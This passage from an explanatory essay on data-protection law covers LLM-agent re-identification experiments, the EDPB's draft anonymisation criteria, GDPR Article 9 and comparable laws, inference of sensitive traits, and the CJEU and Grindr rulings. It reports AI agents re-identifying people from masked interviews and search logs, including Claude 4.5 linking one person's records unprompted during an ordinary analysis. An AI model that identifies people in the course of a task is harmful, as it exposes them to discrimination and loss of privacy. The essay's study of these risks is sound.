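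*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers, using general-purpose agents that were given a plain description of the task instead of a matching formula. GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79.2% of the time from two ratings with deliberately blurred scores and dates, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3%, with wide variation between samples. With eight ratings, every method reached at least 97%.

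Agents also identified people when nobody had asked them to. Ko and colleagues created pairs of small tables in which exactly one person appeared in both, then asked agents for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% or less on average, but made the analysis somewhat worse.

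*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tests how much masking names protects people from re-identification. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The five best of the 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases that the software did not mask, such as a job described together with a project and a period of time.

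Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate on the 143 interviews from 75.1% to 34.2%. Even then, several models identified the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

Wen and Li also turned off web search for some models. Three of these models, which anyone can download, still named 15% to 28% of the 822 people from what they had retained from training. The outside information an attacker needs may therefore already be in the model.

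### How the reply holds up

For text, these experiments undermine the argument that successful attacks mostly exploit poor de-identification. Publishers of conversation datasets commonly mask names, so it is hard to blame the results on unusual carelessness. The objection that a unique record is not necessarily an identifiable one doesn't apply either, because the researchers counted correct identifications.

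But the people in these tests were unusually easy to find. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and the people behind the synthetic interviews had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum with links to other pages about them. Success was much rarer with less selective material. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Ko and colleagues' agent identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations, which came from at most 12 users.

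None of these experiments attacked a medical table that met a recognised standard, so they do not contradict the figure of 13 in 100,000, but that figure dates from before language models could search the web. *What is the patient re-identification risk* also reports no further re-identification methods in the literature for secure systems that prevent researchers from bringing in other datasets. Nora's note would be much safer in such a system than on a public website, even with identical wording.

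If the hospital wanted to publish the note, masking her name would not justify calling the note non-personal. Rewriting the revealing passages would protect her better, but the details that identify a patient are often the ones that make a note useful. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested a rewriting method that kept 72% to 76% of the useful content by the paper's own measure. The method led to fewer re-identifications than the others tested, except those based on differential privacy.

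### The EDPB's three draft criteria

The EDPB's draft guidelines, on which consultation closed on 30 October 2026, propose three criteria for checking whether a dataset is anonymous. All three help apply the legal test of whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person.

No Record Isolation requires that no combination of values in the dataset be unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of five patient records with sex, birth date, postcode and an autoimmune disease. All five combinations differ, so the dataset fails. Read literally, the criterion applies to every column, including the diagnosis. In the six-row table above, the three patients in their forties would fail and the three with lung cancer would pass, even though a neighbour could more easily learn the diagnosis of someone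 in the lung cancer group.

No Linkage requires that no record can be linked "with certainty or high likelihood" to a record about the same person in another dataset, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. In another example that PPC Land describes, a board-game shop deletes its customers' names but keeps their purchases. The shop's data fail this test if the purchases match the collections that players list on a public website. The EDPB expects data to pass more easily when nobody has recorded similar information elsewhere, as with an opinion survey without demographic questions.

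No Inference requires that nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the dataset rather than on general knowledge. A bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and use this to judge a new applicant. The conclusion affects the applicant, but the applicant was never in the records, so the records can still meet the requirement.

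The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on someone's record by producing the anonymised data again without that record and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If a study finds that smokers get more lung disease, anyone can make a guess about a particular smoker, whether or not that smoker took part. If the guess works only when the smoker's own record is included, the data fail the test.

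Totals and averages can fail this criterion too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report gives the cost of a team of five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both reports knows that the sixth earns €70,000. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) similarly rebuilt individual records from published tables, on a national scale. For the most exposed residents, about 95% of the identifications were correct. These people differed in race or ethnicity from most of their neighbours, were the only people of their sex and age band in their block, and lived in blocks where the tables allowed only one reconstruction.

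### Why failing one criterion does not settle the matter

A dataset that meets all three criteria can be presumed anonymous, although Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the draft elsewhere says only that such data "may be" anonymous. If a dataset fails one criterion, the next step is to check whether the weakness would allow someone to identify a person.

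PPC Land describes a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails the No Record Isolation criterion. But the survey can still be anonymous if nothing in the answers points to a particular customer. This is the EDPB's version of the argument that a unique record does not necessarily identify a person. The experiments with language models suggest that free-text answers need careful checking before anyone relies on that argument.

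If two tables match only on sex, birth year and part of a postcode, and many people share those values, joining them identifies nobody. The EDPB would test the joined table against the three criteria again, since the second table may have added more revealing information. An analyst may also infer salaries for a large workforce and get one right without knowing which one. That does not violate No Inference, because the analyst cannot rely on the result for any particular employee.

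Whether data counts as personal can depend on who is likely to see it. In one EDPB example, a research institute holds a table of patient data. Someone could use it to learn a patient's diagnosis, but only if they knew the patient's sex, birth year and partial postcode, and knew that the patient was included. Friends and relatives may know all this, but the institute concludes that they are extremely unlikely to obtain the table. That conclusion would be wrong if a patient's neighbour who knew these details worked at the institute and had access to the table.

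The EDPB allows organisations to skip this analysis of individual recipients and assume that everyone has the same access and abilities. This simplified approach may lead them to protect data that are already anonymous. If they use the fuller, contextual approach, they may overlook someone who can identify a patient and wrongly treat the data as anonymous.

### When anonymous data become personal again

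A dataset that meets the criteria today may fail them later because a leak elsewhere reveals information that links the data to people, or a search that was too laborious becomes easy. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of finding outside information and combining it. It therefore recommends leaving a safety margin when judging what recipients can do. Once the data count as personal again, the organisation is accountable for how it uses them.

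Wen and Li's results show how quickly a margin of safety against re-identification can disappear. On their 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Both models had the same text and web search tool. Neither figure is a general success rate, because Wen and Li chose interviews in which at least one model had identified the person.

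In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Twenty years later, Ko and colleagues excluded AOL histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 others that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Identifying someone from their history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or a family crisis.

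## Sensitive data and how laws list it

Once a record counts as personal data, European law protects it more strictly if it contains certain kinds of information. Article 9 of the GDPR, headed *Processing of special categories of personal data*, lists them. It covers data that reveal a person's:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

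It also covers:

- genetic data
- biometric data, such as fingerprints, when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely
- health data
- data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation

The list is complete. Bank balances, home addresses and passwords are not on it, however much harm a leak of them could do.

### What the label changes

A developer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to use ordinary personal data. One basis, "legitimate interests", lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Article 9 bans the use of the listed data unless one of ten exceptions applies, including explicit consent, medical care by staff with a duty of secrecy, legal claims, and research that has a basis in EU or national law.

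Legitimate interests is not among the exceptions. *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), by the think tank CIPL, describes how the Italian media group GEDI planned to rely on legitimate interests to share its editorial content with OpenAI for training. Some of the content was sensitive, and Italy's data-protection authority sent GEDI a formal warning.

Even when an exception lifts the ban, the developer still needs an ordinary legal basis, as the UK version of *Article 9* now states expressly. Nora Hale's hospital can use her diagnosis to treat her under the exception for medical care, but training a disease predictor on it is harder to justify. The hospital would have to show that the training was necessary for providing or managing care, qualify for the research exception, or get Nora's explicit consent.

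### From Convention 108 to the GDPR

CIPL traces the idea of sensitive data to European privacy laws of the 1970s, whose drafters had the continent's recent history in mind. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, put the idea into a treaty, Convention 108 (*ETS 108*, 1981). Article 6 covered racial origin, political opinions, religious or other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. Countries could allow computer processing of such data only if their laws provided appropriate safeguards.

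According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), the risk of harm generally depends on the context in which someone uses the data rather than the type of data. The listed categories are exceptions. They include only what every member state considered especially sensitive, and each state can add more. The report gives trade union membership as an example of disagreement. Some countries might consider it a privacy risk in itself, while others might consider it one only when it was closely connected with political or religious views.

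The EU's 1995 directive, which preceded the GDPR, listed union membership as sensitive data. The GDPR added genetic data, biometric data and sexual orientation. The Council of Europe made similar additions to its own treaty in *Convention 108+* (2018), which still lists criminal offences. The GDPR covers those in a separate article. American states have followed, and the law professor Daniel Solove wrote on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that all the new state consumer privacy laws recognised sensitive data.

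In both versions of the treaty, "health" covers past, present and future health, as well as information that a person is well. A disease predictor needs rows from healthy patients for comparison, and those rows are health data, just as Nora's is.

### The German census judgment

Two years after Convention 108, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1983) considered what makes data sensitive but did not list sensitive types of data. The case concerned a national census that required residents to answer questions about matters such as housing and religion. The court ruled that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning they can in principle decide who learns and uses their personal data.

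In the court's view, how seriously the state interferes with this right when it demands information depends less on the kind of information than on how the state could use it. The possible uses depend on the state's purposes and on how computers can store and link records. A fact that looks trivial may become important when linked to others, so the court refused to presume that any data were insignificant once computers processed them.

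The court allowed the census to ask about membership of a religious community, even though religion was on the Convention's list. But it struck down provisions that let authorities correct local population registers using census answers, including details as ordinary as names and addresses.

The judgment distinguished between kinds of information by requiring lawmakers to consider whether a question could stigmatise people, for example as drug addicts or convicts. This is close to the reasoning behind a list. The judgment concerned what a state may force its citizens to disclose, so it set no direct rule for companies that train models. But if its reasoning is right, a developer cannot tell how sensitive a table is from the column names alone. The developer would also have to know how others might use the data and what other information they might link to it.

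### Five laws compared

Later laws give different weight to the type of data and to the harm it could cause.

| Law | How it defines sensitive data | What the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | A complete list | Use is illegal unless an exception applies |
| Consumer Privacy Act (California) | A complete list, minus publicly available information | People can tell a business to limit its use of the data |
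| Personal Information Protection Law (China, 2021) | Data whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, with examples | The user needs a specific purpose, real necessity and, if relying on consent, a separate consent |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act (India, 2023) | No sensitive category | Nothing, though children's data have extra rules |
| Justice Department rule (US, 2025) | Six kinds of data, above set numbers of people | Deals that give certain countries access are illegal or restricted |

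India's Act has no list to compare. The other four laws name these items:

| Item | GDPR | California | China | US Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sex life or sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
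| Union membership | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Political opinions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Precise location | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finances | No | Account details with an access code | Financial accounts | Yes |
| Identity numbers | No | Yes | No | If linked to other data |
| Children's data | No | Under 16 | Under 14 | No |
| Neural data | No | Yes | No | No |

A "no" for China means only that the law does not name the item. The law's list gives examples, so other data also count as sensitive if a leak could easily cause the kinds of harm the law describes.

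Only health and biometric data are on all four lists. Political opinions have been on European lists since 1981 but are missing from the other three. However, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) include political party offices in a separate list of "sensitive locations", along with places of worship and domestic violence shelters. A phone's precise location at a party's office is therefore sensitive in California, even though the party's membership list is not.

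Some items on California's list depend on the business as well as the data. Data about a child under 16 are sensitive only if the business knows the child's age or wilfully disregards it. The contents of emails and text messages are sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. A company that bought an archive of other people's emails to train a language model would therefore hold sensitive data, even if the emails were only about lunch plans. Under the GDPR, the company would have to examine what the emails revealed to determine whether they were sensitive.

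*SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) added neural data to California's list of sensitive data. Neural data means measurements of activity in a person's nervous system, such as readings from a brain-sensing headset. It does not include information inferred from non-neural data.

California has the longest of these lists, but classifying data as sensitive has a fairly weak effect there. According to a California Assembly analysis, the main difference from ordinary personal data is that people can limit how a business uses their sensitive data. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the legislature passed AB 1542, a bill to ban the sale of sensitive data, in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

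India's 2023 Act does not list sensitive data. It is due to replace rules from 2011 that did, including passwords, financial information and medical records. The government can still consider how sensitive data is when deciding which organisations should have heavier duties.

The American federal rule is the furthest from the European model. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), issued by the Justice Department, limits deals that would give countries such as China and Russia access to large collections of Americans' data. The whole rule has been in effect since 6 October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). The rule's definition of sensitive personal data covers personal identifiers, precise location, biometric identifiers, health data, financial data and "human 'omic data", which means genetic and related molecular data.

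The U.S. federal rule on bulk sensitive personal data applies even to anonymised or encrypted data (*Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data*, 2025). Georgia Tech warns its researchers that de-identified data are not exempt. The rule's thresholds, set out in *Title 28* of the federal regulations, include more than 10,000 people for health or financial data and more than 100,000 for identifiers.

Under European law, a hospital's table would no longer count as personal or sensitive data once it was truly anonymised. But if Nora were an American patient in a table of 20,000 people, her row would still be sensitive under the Justice Department's rule after anonymisation. This makes sense for a national security rule, since a foreign intelligence service may have its own files that reveal who the patients are.

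### Three reasons and three hard cases

Lawmakers and scholars have offered several reasons for giving some data extra protection. The explanatory report to Convention 108+ mentions discrimination, injury to a person's dignity or physical integrity, and intrusion into the most intimate parts of life. The American law professor Paul Ohm examined dozens of laws for his article *Sensitive Information* (2015) and found four factors behind their choices:

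- whether the information could be used to harm someone
- how likely that harm is
- whether people usually share the information in confidence, as with a doctor
- whether the majority of people worry about the risk

Ohm concluded that sensitivity is mainly about harm. He recommended that lawmakers use threat modelling, a method from computer security for working out who might misuse the data and how. On that basis he argued for protecting precise location, which California and the Justice Department have since added to their lists of sensitive data.

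Nora's diagnosis should be protected because she could lose a job through discrimination, because it is intimate, and because the harm from a leak could be severe, since she could not undo it. In other cases, these three reasons lead to different conclusions about whether to protect the data.

A leaked home address could be fatal for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, even though most people's addresses are known to neighbours, friends and delivery drivers. The case for protecting her address rests on the severity of that harm, since an address is not intimate and gives little reason to discriminate against her. The GDPR does not list addresses as sensitive. California's "precise geolocation" category covers only data that come from a device, so it includes phone location data showing where she lives but not the same address typed into a delivery form.

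The Justice Department's rule counts an address as sensitive personal data if it is linked to a medical condition, but not if it is linked only to other contact details, such as a name and phone number (*What is “Bulk U.S. Sensitive Personal Data”?*, 2025). Someone's former partner could still find them with only a name and address.

China's test of likely harm could cover her address, but only someone who knew that she was hiding could apply it correctly. A developer with 100,000 delivery addresses has no column that shows which one is hers. Treating them all as sensitive would protect her, but it would also restrict a great deal of mostly harmless data. A law can also single out people instead of data. Technology Law reports that a 2026 California law, AB 883, lets judges and elected state officials use a state platform to have data brokers delete their information within 10 days. To get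 similar protection, a woman in hiding would first have to tell someone that she was at risk, because that isn't public knowledge the way a judge's job is.

A street photograph might show one person in a wheelchair and another in a headscarf. Anyone on the street could see both, so intimacy is a weak reason to protect these details. Preventing discrimination is a much stronger reason, because an employer who sorted job applicants by their photographs could reject both people. Yet under the GDPR's *Recital 51*, not every photograph should be treated as special category data, and under the report on Convention 108+, whether an image is sensitive depends on the purpose of the processing. A picture of someone with a broken leg is sensitive only if the processing relies on the health information in it. Ordinary security footage from a shopping area generally is not sensitive.

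The purpose of processing does not always match its risk either. CIPL points out that self-driving cars need to tell a person in a wheelchair from a person sitting down. Training a program to do this uses health information from the pictures, so the processing is sensitive under the report's wording. But the aim is to avoid hitting the person, and removing such pictures from the training set could make the car more dangerous to wheelchair users. The developer also has no practical way to get explicit consent from everyone who passes the camera.

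A politician's party membership is on the GDPR's list because it reveals political opinions. Unlike the hidden address, it is already public on ballot papers, so publishing it again reveals nothing intimate and, in a stable democracy, is unlikely to harm her. The GDPR mostly resolves this with an exception, because its ban does not apply to data that a person has "manifestly made public". California does not list political opinions, and it also excludes publicly available information. India's Act does not apply to personal data that people have published themselves.

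The GDPR's exception depends on who published the fact. If a newspaper exposes someone as a secret party member, that person has not made their membership public. A developer who collects web pages to train a language model will find both memberships that people disclosed themselves and memberships that others exposed, sometimes in nearly identical sentences.

### How well a list can follow its reasons

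The risk of discrimination best explains the GDPR's list, since employers and governments have often mistreated people over their ethnic origin, beliefs, union membership or sexuality. However, the list omits sex and age, which are also common grounds for discrimination. Intimacy explains why the list includes health and sex life, but not why it includes union membership. It would also justify listing private letters, which only California does. The severity of possible harm explains the list least well, since the list covers a record of a mild cold but not a bank password or the address of a woman in hiding.

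In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that the legal categories of sensitive data are arbitrary and lack a coherent theory. He adds that if they include data that indirectly reveal a listed fact, nearly all personal data may be sensitive. CIPL, which belongs to a law firm, wants lawmakers to focus on sensitive uses instead of categories. It cites Canada's privacy law, which accepts that sensitivity can depend on context.

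Supporters of lists can reply that a list doesn't need a single theory to be useful. A developer can check a table for a diagnosis column before training, without predicting what a stranger might do with it. A regulator can enforce the ban without proving that anyone was harmed, which matters for trained models because a leak may go unnoticed for years.

History also supports listing sensitive types of data. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. During the German occupation, officials used these registers to find Jews for deportation. Anyone assessing the likely harm when the cards were filled in would probably have found little to worry about. A list has an advantage over a test based on present use because it protects such data whatever the current holder intends. But the officials also needed the addresses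 on the cards, and neither the GDPR nor the Council of Europe's treaties list addresses as sensitive.

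## Ordinary data that reveal sensitive facts

A list of sensitive data is easy to apply when someone has written the listed fact down, as in a diagnosis column. But an order for hay-fever tablets or the name of a man's husband can reveal the same kind of fact in a table that has no such column. Solove rests much of his case against the legal category on data like these. His argument has three steps:

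1. Ordinary personal data allow people, and especially machine-learning programs, to infer sensitive facts.
2. Many privacy laws treat data that permit such inferences as sensitive.
3. Nearly all personal data can therefore be sensitive, and the label no longer distinguishes anything.

Solove concludes that most organisations already process vast amounts of data illegally, and that the law should focus on harm and risk instead of on whether data is sensitive. If he is right, a developer gains nothing by separating sensitive data from other personal data, because almost all of it would count as sensitive.

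### Inferences from likes, posts and photographs

The best-known early evidence comes from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They had the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers, an average of 170 each, and facts from the volunteers' profiles and surveys. They reduced each person's likes to 100 numbers, based on which likes tend to occur together, and trained a simple statistical model to predict traits from those numbers.

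Given one gay man and one straight man, the model rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure was 95% for distinguishing black users from white users, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, 82% for Christians and Muslims, and only 65% for drug use. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model mostly relied on less obvious likes, such as those for musicians and television shows.

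Kosinski and his co-authors needed thousands of volunteers whose traits they already knew, but a language model can guess one person's traits from their writing without such data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight traits, including location, age, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

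The 85% figure partly measures agreement between the model and people, because human readers supplied the correct answers by studying the users' posts. It also covers only traits that the readers could work out, and many users may reveal less. None of the eight traits is on the GDPR's list, although place of birth can suggest ethnic origin. The experiment is good evidence that posts reveal more than their authors intend, but it did not directly test how often they reveal religion, health or sexual orientation.

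Models can make similar guesses from photographs. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models on pictures people posted on Reddit, many of which showed rooms, objects or views rather than the person who posted them. The best model inferred traits with 77.6% accuracy.

Inferences from faces are more contentious. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Kosinski reported that a program could distinguish gay from straight men in 81% of pairs, and gay from straight women in 74%, using one dating-site photograph of each person. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that the program could have relied on glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle instead of the shape of the face. This dispute matters little for privacy, because a photograph can reveal someone's orientation under either explanation, but it does affect how far the result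 applies to other kinds of photograph. People choose dating photographs to attract a partner, so a passport photograph may reveal much less.

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones were much better at naming people in Wen and Li's interview experiments. Guessing someone's religion is a different task, but it also requires noticing small clues and combining them with general knowledge, so the older figures probably understate what current models can infer.

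The evidence is strongest for collections of data, such as 170 likes or a long history of comments. A single like for a popular band reveals almost nothing about a person. The evidence therefore supports Solove's first step well for the large, varied files that developers use to train language models, but less well for a small table with a few ordinary columns.

### What a positive guess is worth

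Even an accurate program is often wrong when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 5% of people have a certain trait. A program has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of those who have the trait, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Among 1,000 people, the results would be:

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
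| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged people, or 32%, have the trait. The program's error rate is low, but there are 19 times as many people without the trait as with it, so it flags more people wrongly than correctly.

Still, the flag raises a person's chance of having the trait from 5% to 32%. It multiplies the odds by nine, from 5:95 to 45:95, because people with the trait are nine times as likely to be flagged as people without it (90% versus 10%). A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 405:95, or an 81% chance. Real clues also add up, but usually more slowly than this, because they tend to overlap. For example, people who like one musician tend to like similar ones.

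The result also depends on how common the trait is in the dataset. If half the people had the trait, 90% of the flags would be right. A developer who measures how revealing a column is in one population therefore cannot reuse the answer for a different one.

Wang and Kosinski worked through a similar case with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men their program scored highest, 47 were gay, including nine of the top ten. Someone who wanted to expose gay men could target only the few with the highest scores.

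A wrong guess can do harm even though it reveals no secret. An employer who avoids people he believes to be ill will reject a healthy applicant whom a program has flagged as ill. In the example above, he would reject 95 healthy people and 45 ill ones. The healthy applicants may also find it hard to object, since they may never learn why they were rejected, and disproving the guess would mean disclosing their medical history.

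GPT-4 could make its guesses from the Reddit comments it read without having memorised anything about the users, so the guesses were not leakage. But leakage can make such guesses possible. If a language model reproduces someone's harmless-looking posts from its training data, whoever extracts them can give them to another model and ask about that person's health.

### A partner's name and a pharmacy order

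Laws can cover such an inference only once somebody has made it, or they can also cover the data that would allow it. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) includes health information that a company derives from other data, for example by machine learning. Colorado's privacy rules cover sensitive inferences that a company makes and uses to indicate someone's religion, health or other listed traits. Under rules like these, a list of Facebook likes can remain ordinary data until a company makes such an inference from it. Only laws that cover the source data lead to the collapse that Solove describes, and the EU's highest court has interpreted the GDPR as covering such data.

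The first main judgment on ordinary data that reveal sensitive facts is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, from August 2022. To prevent corruption, Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. OT, the director of one such body, objected.

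A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but anyone who reads that a man has a male partner can deduce his likely sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data because readers can infer the orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" (quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran).

According to the law firm Wiggin, the court refused to treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others, because doing so would not fit the GDPR as a whole. The wording of Article 9 left some room for a distinction, since it covers data "revealing" beliefs or ethnic origin but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The word "concerning" might suggest that a more direct connection is necessary.

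Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* suggests that people could now object to the online publication of information from which others can infer sensitive facts, unless publishing it is strictly necessary. A woman's name on a man's declaration suggests that he is straight, and the GDPR protects every sexual orientation. On the court's reasoning, a payroll file with a column for spouses' names could therefore be sensitive for every married employee. Solove warns about this kind of result, and the judgment gives no clear way to avoid it.

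In the second case, a German pharmacist sued a competitor, trading as Lindenapotheke, who sold medicines through Amazon. Customers did not need a prescription, but by law only pharmacies could sell these medicines. The pharmacist argued that Lindenapotheke was processing customers' health data without their consent. An Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, thought such orders did not count as health data, partly because people also buy medicines for others or just in case they need them.

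According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the CJEU held in *Case C‑21/23* (2024) that purchase data concern health if they allow conclusions about the health of an identifiable person. The judges accepted that the customer might not be the one who takes the medicine, but held that "a certain degree of probability" was enough. They added that an order might also reveal the health of an identifiable relative. The news site PYMNTS reports that orders for other people may fall under the stricter rules.

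The judgment gives no percentage for how probable an inference about a person's health must be for the data to count as health data, so nobody can say whether a 32% chance would be enough. CEE Legal Matters describes the ability to draw "reliable conclusions" about health as decisive. That may be right if "reliable" only excludes far-fetched guesses, but if it means close to certain, it is hard to reconcile with the judges' own words. An order for hay-fever tablets usually means that someone in the household has hay fever. An order for gluten-free bread is weaker evidence of coeliac disease, and it is unclear from the judgment whether the grocer who sells it holds health data.

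### False claims about a person

In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the court considered an advert that an unknown person had placed on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. EU Law Analysis (2025) reports that the court treated the implied claim about her sex life as sensitive data, whether or not it was true. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) adds that data can fall under Article 9 by indirectly revealing a protected characteristic.

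This means the law can address the harm that wrong guesses do. If a program labels a customer "probably pregnant" and a shop stores the label, the shop cannot escape Article 9 by showing that the customer isn't pregnant. According to the law firm E+H, the classification does not depend on truthfulness. The judgment concerned an advert whose message was plain to any reader, with only its truth in question. It does not make data sensitive merely because somebody might draw a silly conclusion from it.

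*Russmedia* also requires the operator of a marketplace to identify adverts that contain sensitive data before publishing them, according to *CJEU Case C-492/23*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The operator must then check that the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse the advert unless that person has given explicit consent or another exception in Article 9 applies. An advert for sexual services is fairly easy to identify, but one for a second-hand wheelchair "no longer needed since my operation" might take more thought. The duty is workable only if the category of sensitive data has limits, and the court has not defined them in a way that a program could apply.

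### Is using Grindr sensitive in itself?

Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, made money by sharing information about its users with advertising companies, as many free apps do. In December 2021, Norway's data-protection authority fined it 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million), partly for sharing each user's data together with the app's name or identifier. The data had no field for sexual orientation, so the authority had to decide whether the app's name was enough to reveal it (Datatilsynet, 2021).

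Grindr argued that the fact that someone used its app was not sensitive data under Article 9. Its users could be gay, bisexual, pansexual or straight and curious, so knowing that someone used Grindr would not reveal that person's orientation. Datatilsynet replied that Article 9 can cover data that does not reveal a particular orientation. It pointed out that Grindr described itself in app stores as "Gay chat", that the press called it a gay dating app, and that men and women looking for each other did not usually use it. Datatilsynet concluded that being a user "strongly indicates" that someone belongs to a sexual minority, which is enough to expose the person to discrimination.

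Grindr also relied on the EDPB's guidance on video cameras, under which ordinary footage of someone in a wheelchair is not sensitive unless the operator uses it to deduce something about the person's health. It said it had no such purpose. Datatilsynet answered that a street camera picks up such details by accident, while the operator of a camera inside a mosque or on a cancer ward would know that it picks them up all the time. Footage from the ward would be sensitive even if the hospital wanted it only for security. Sharing the name of a gay dating app is more like filming on the ward.

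Grindr's final objection resembled Solove's. It said that if its data were sensitive, so were the data of many other businesses, such as "gay friendly" hotels and travel agencies that specialise in LGBTQ+ holidays. Datatilsynet replied that most of Grindr's examples were "weaker indications". That is reasonable for a hotel, since straight guests may book it for its location. But the reply depends on the law setting a minimum strength for an inference, and Datatilsynet did not say what that minimum was.

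Grindr lost its appeals against a NOK 65 million fine in Norway. In 2023 the country's Privacy Appeals Board found that Grindr users "most likely" had a sexual orientation different from the majority's, the compliance news service GRIP reports. The Oslo District Court agreed with the data protection authority in 2024. heise online's *Data protection* notes that the ruling mentioned an American organisation that wanted to use Grindr data to report gay priests to the Catholic Church. The Borgarting Court of Appeal also upheld the fine on 21 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*.

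Spain's regulator, the AEPD, closed its own inquiry into Grindr without a penalty, but it did not rule on whether using the app reveals a person's sexual orientation. *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* only repeats Grindr's denial that it does. The agency examined only the consent system that Grindr introduced in April 2020 and found no breach in it. The Norwegian case was about the earlier system.

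Datatilsynet, the Norwegian authority, has since applied its view to a company that received the data. Xandr, an advertising firm that Microsoft bought in 2022, took part in the automated auctions that decide which advert a user sees. In October 2026 Datatilsynet fined it 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) for its conduct between July 2018 and April 2020. EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) lists the data that the authority could prove Xandr processed: the fact that people used Grindr, their IP addresses, and their advertising IDs, which are numbers that phones give to apps so that advertisers can recognise each phone.

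Xandr argued that it was following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. The authority held that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and had to check for itself that the consent was valid. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that Xandr can still appeal.

A developer who buys app-usage logs to train an advertising model is in a similar position to Xandr. Even if the logs contain only device numbers and app names, and the seller described them as ordinary data, the Norwegian authority's view is that the buyer must recognise what some of those names reveal. Someone could check a few hundred well-known apps by hand. A log with millions of web addresses is much harder to check, and many of the addresses will indicate sensitive facts only weakly. The authority gave no rule for those weaker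 indications.

### Narrower readings of the law

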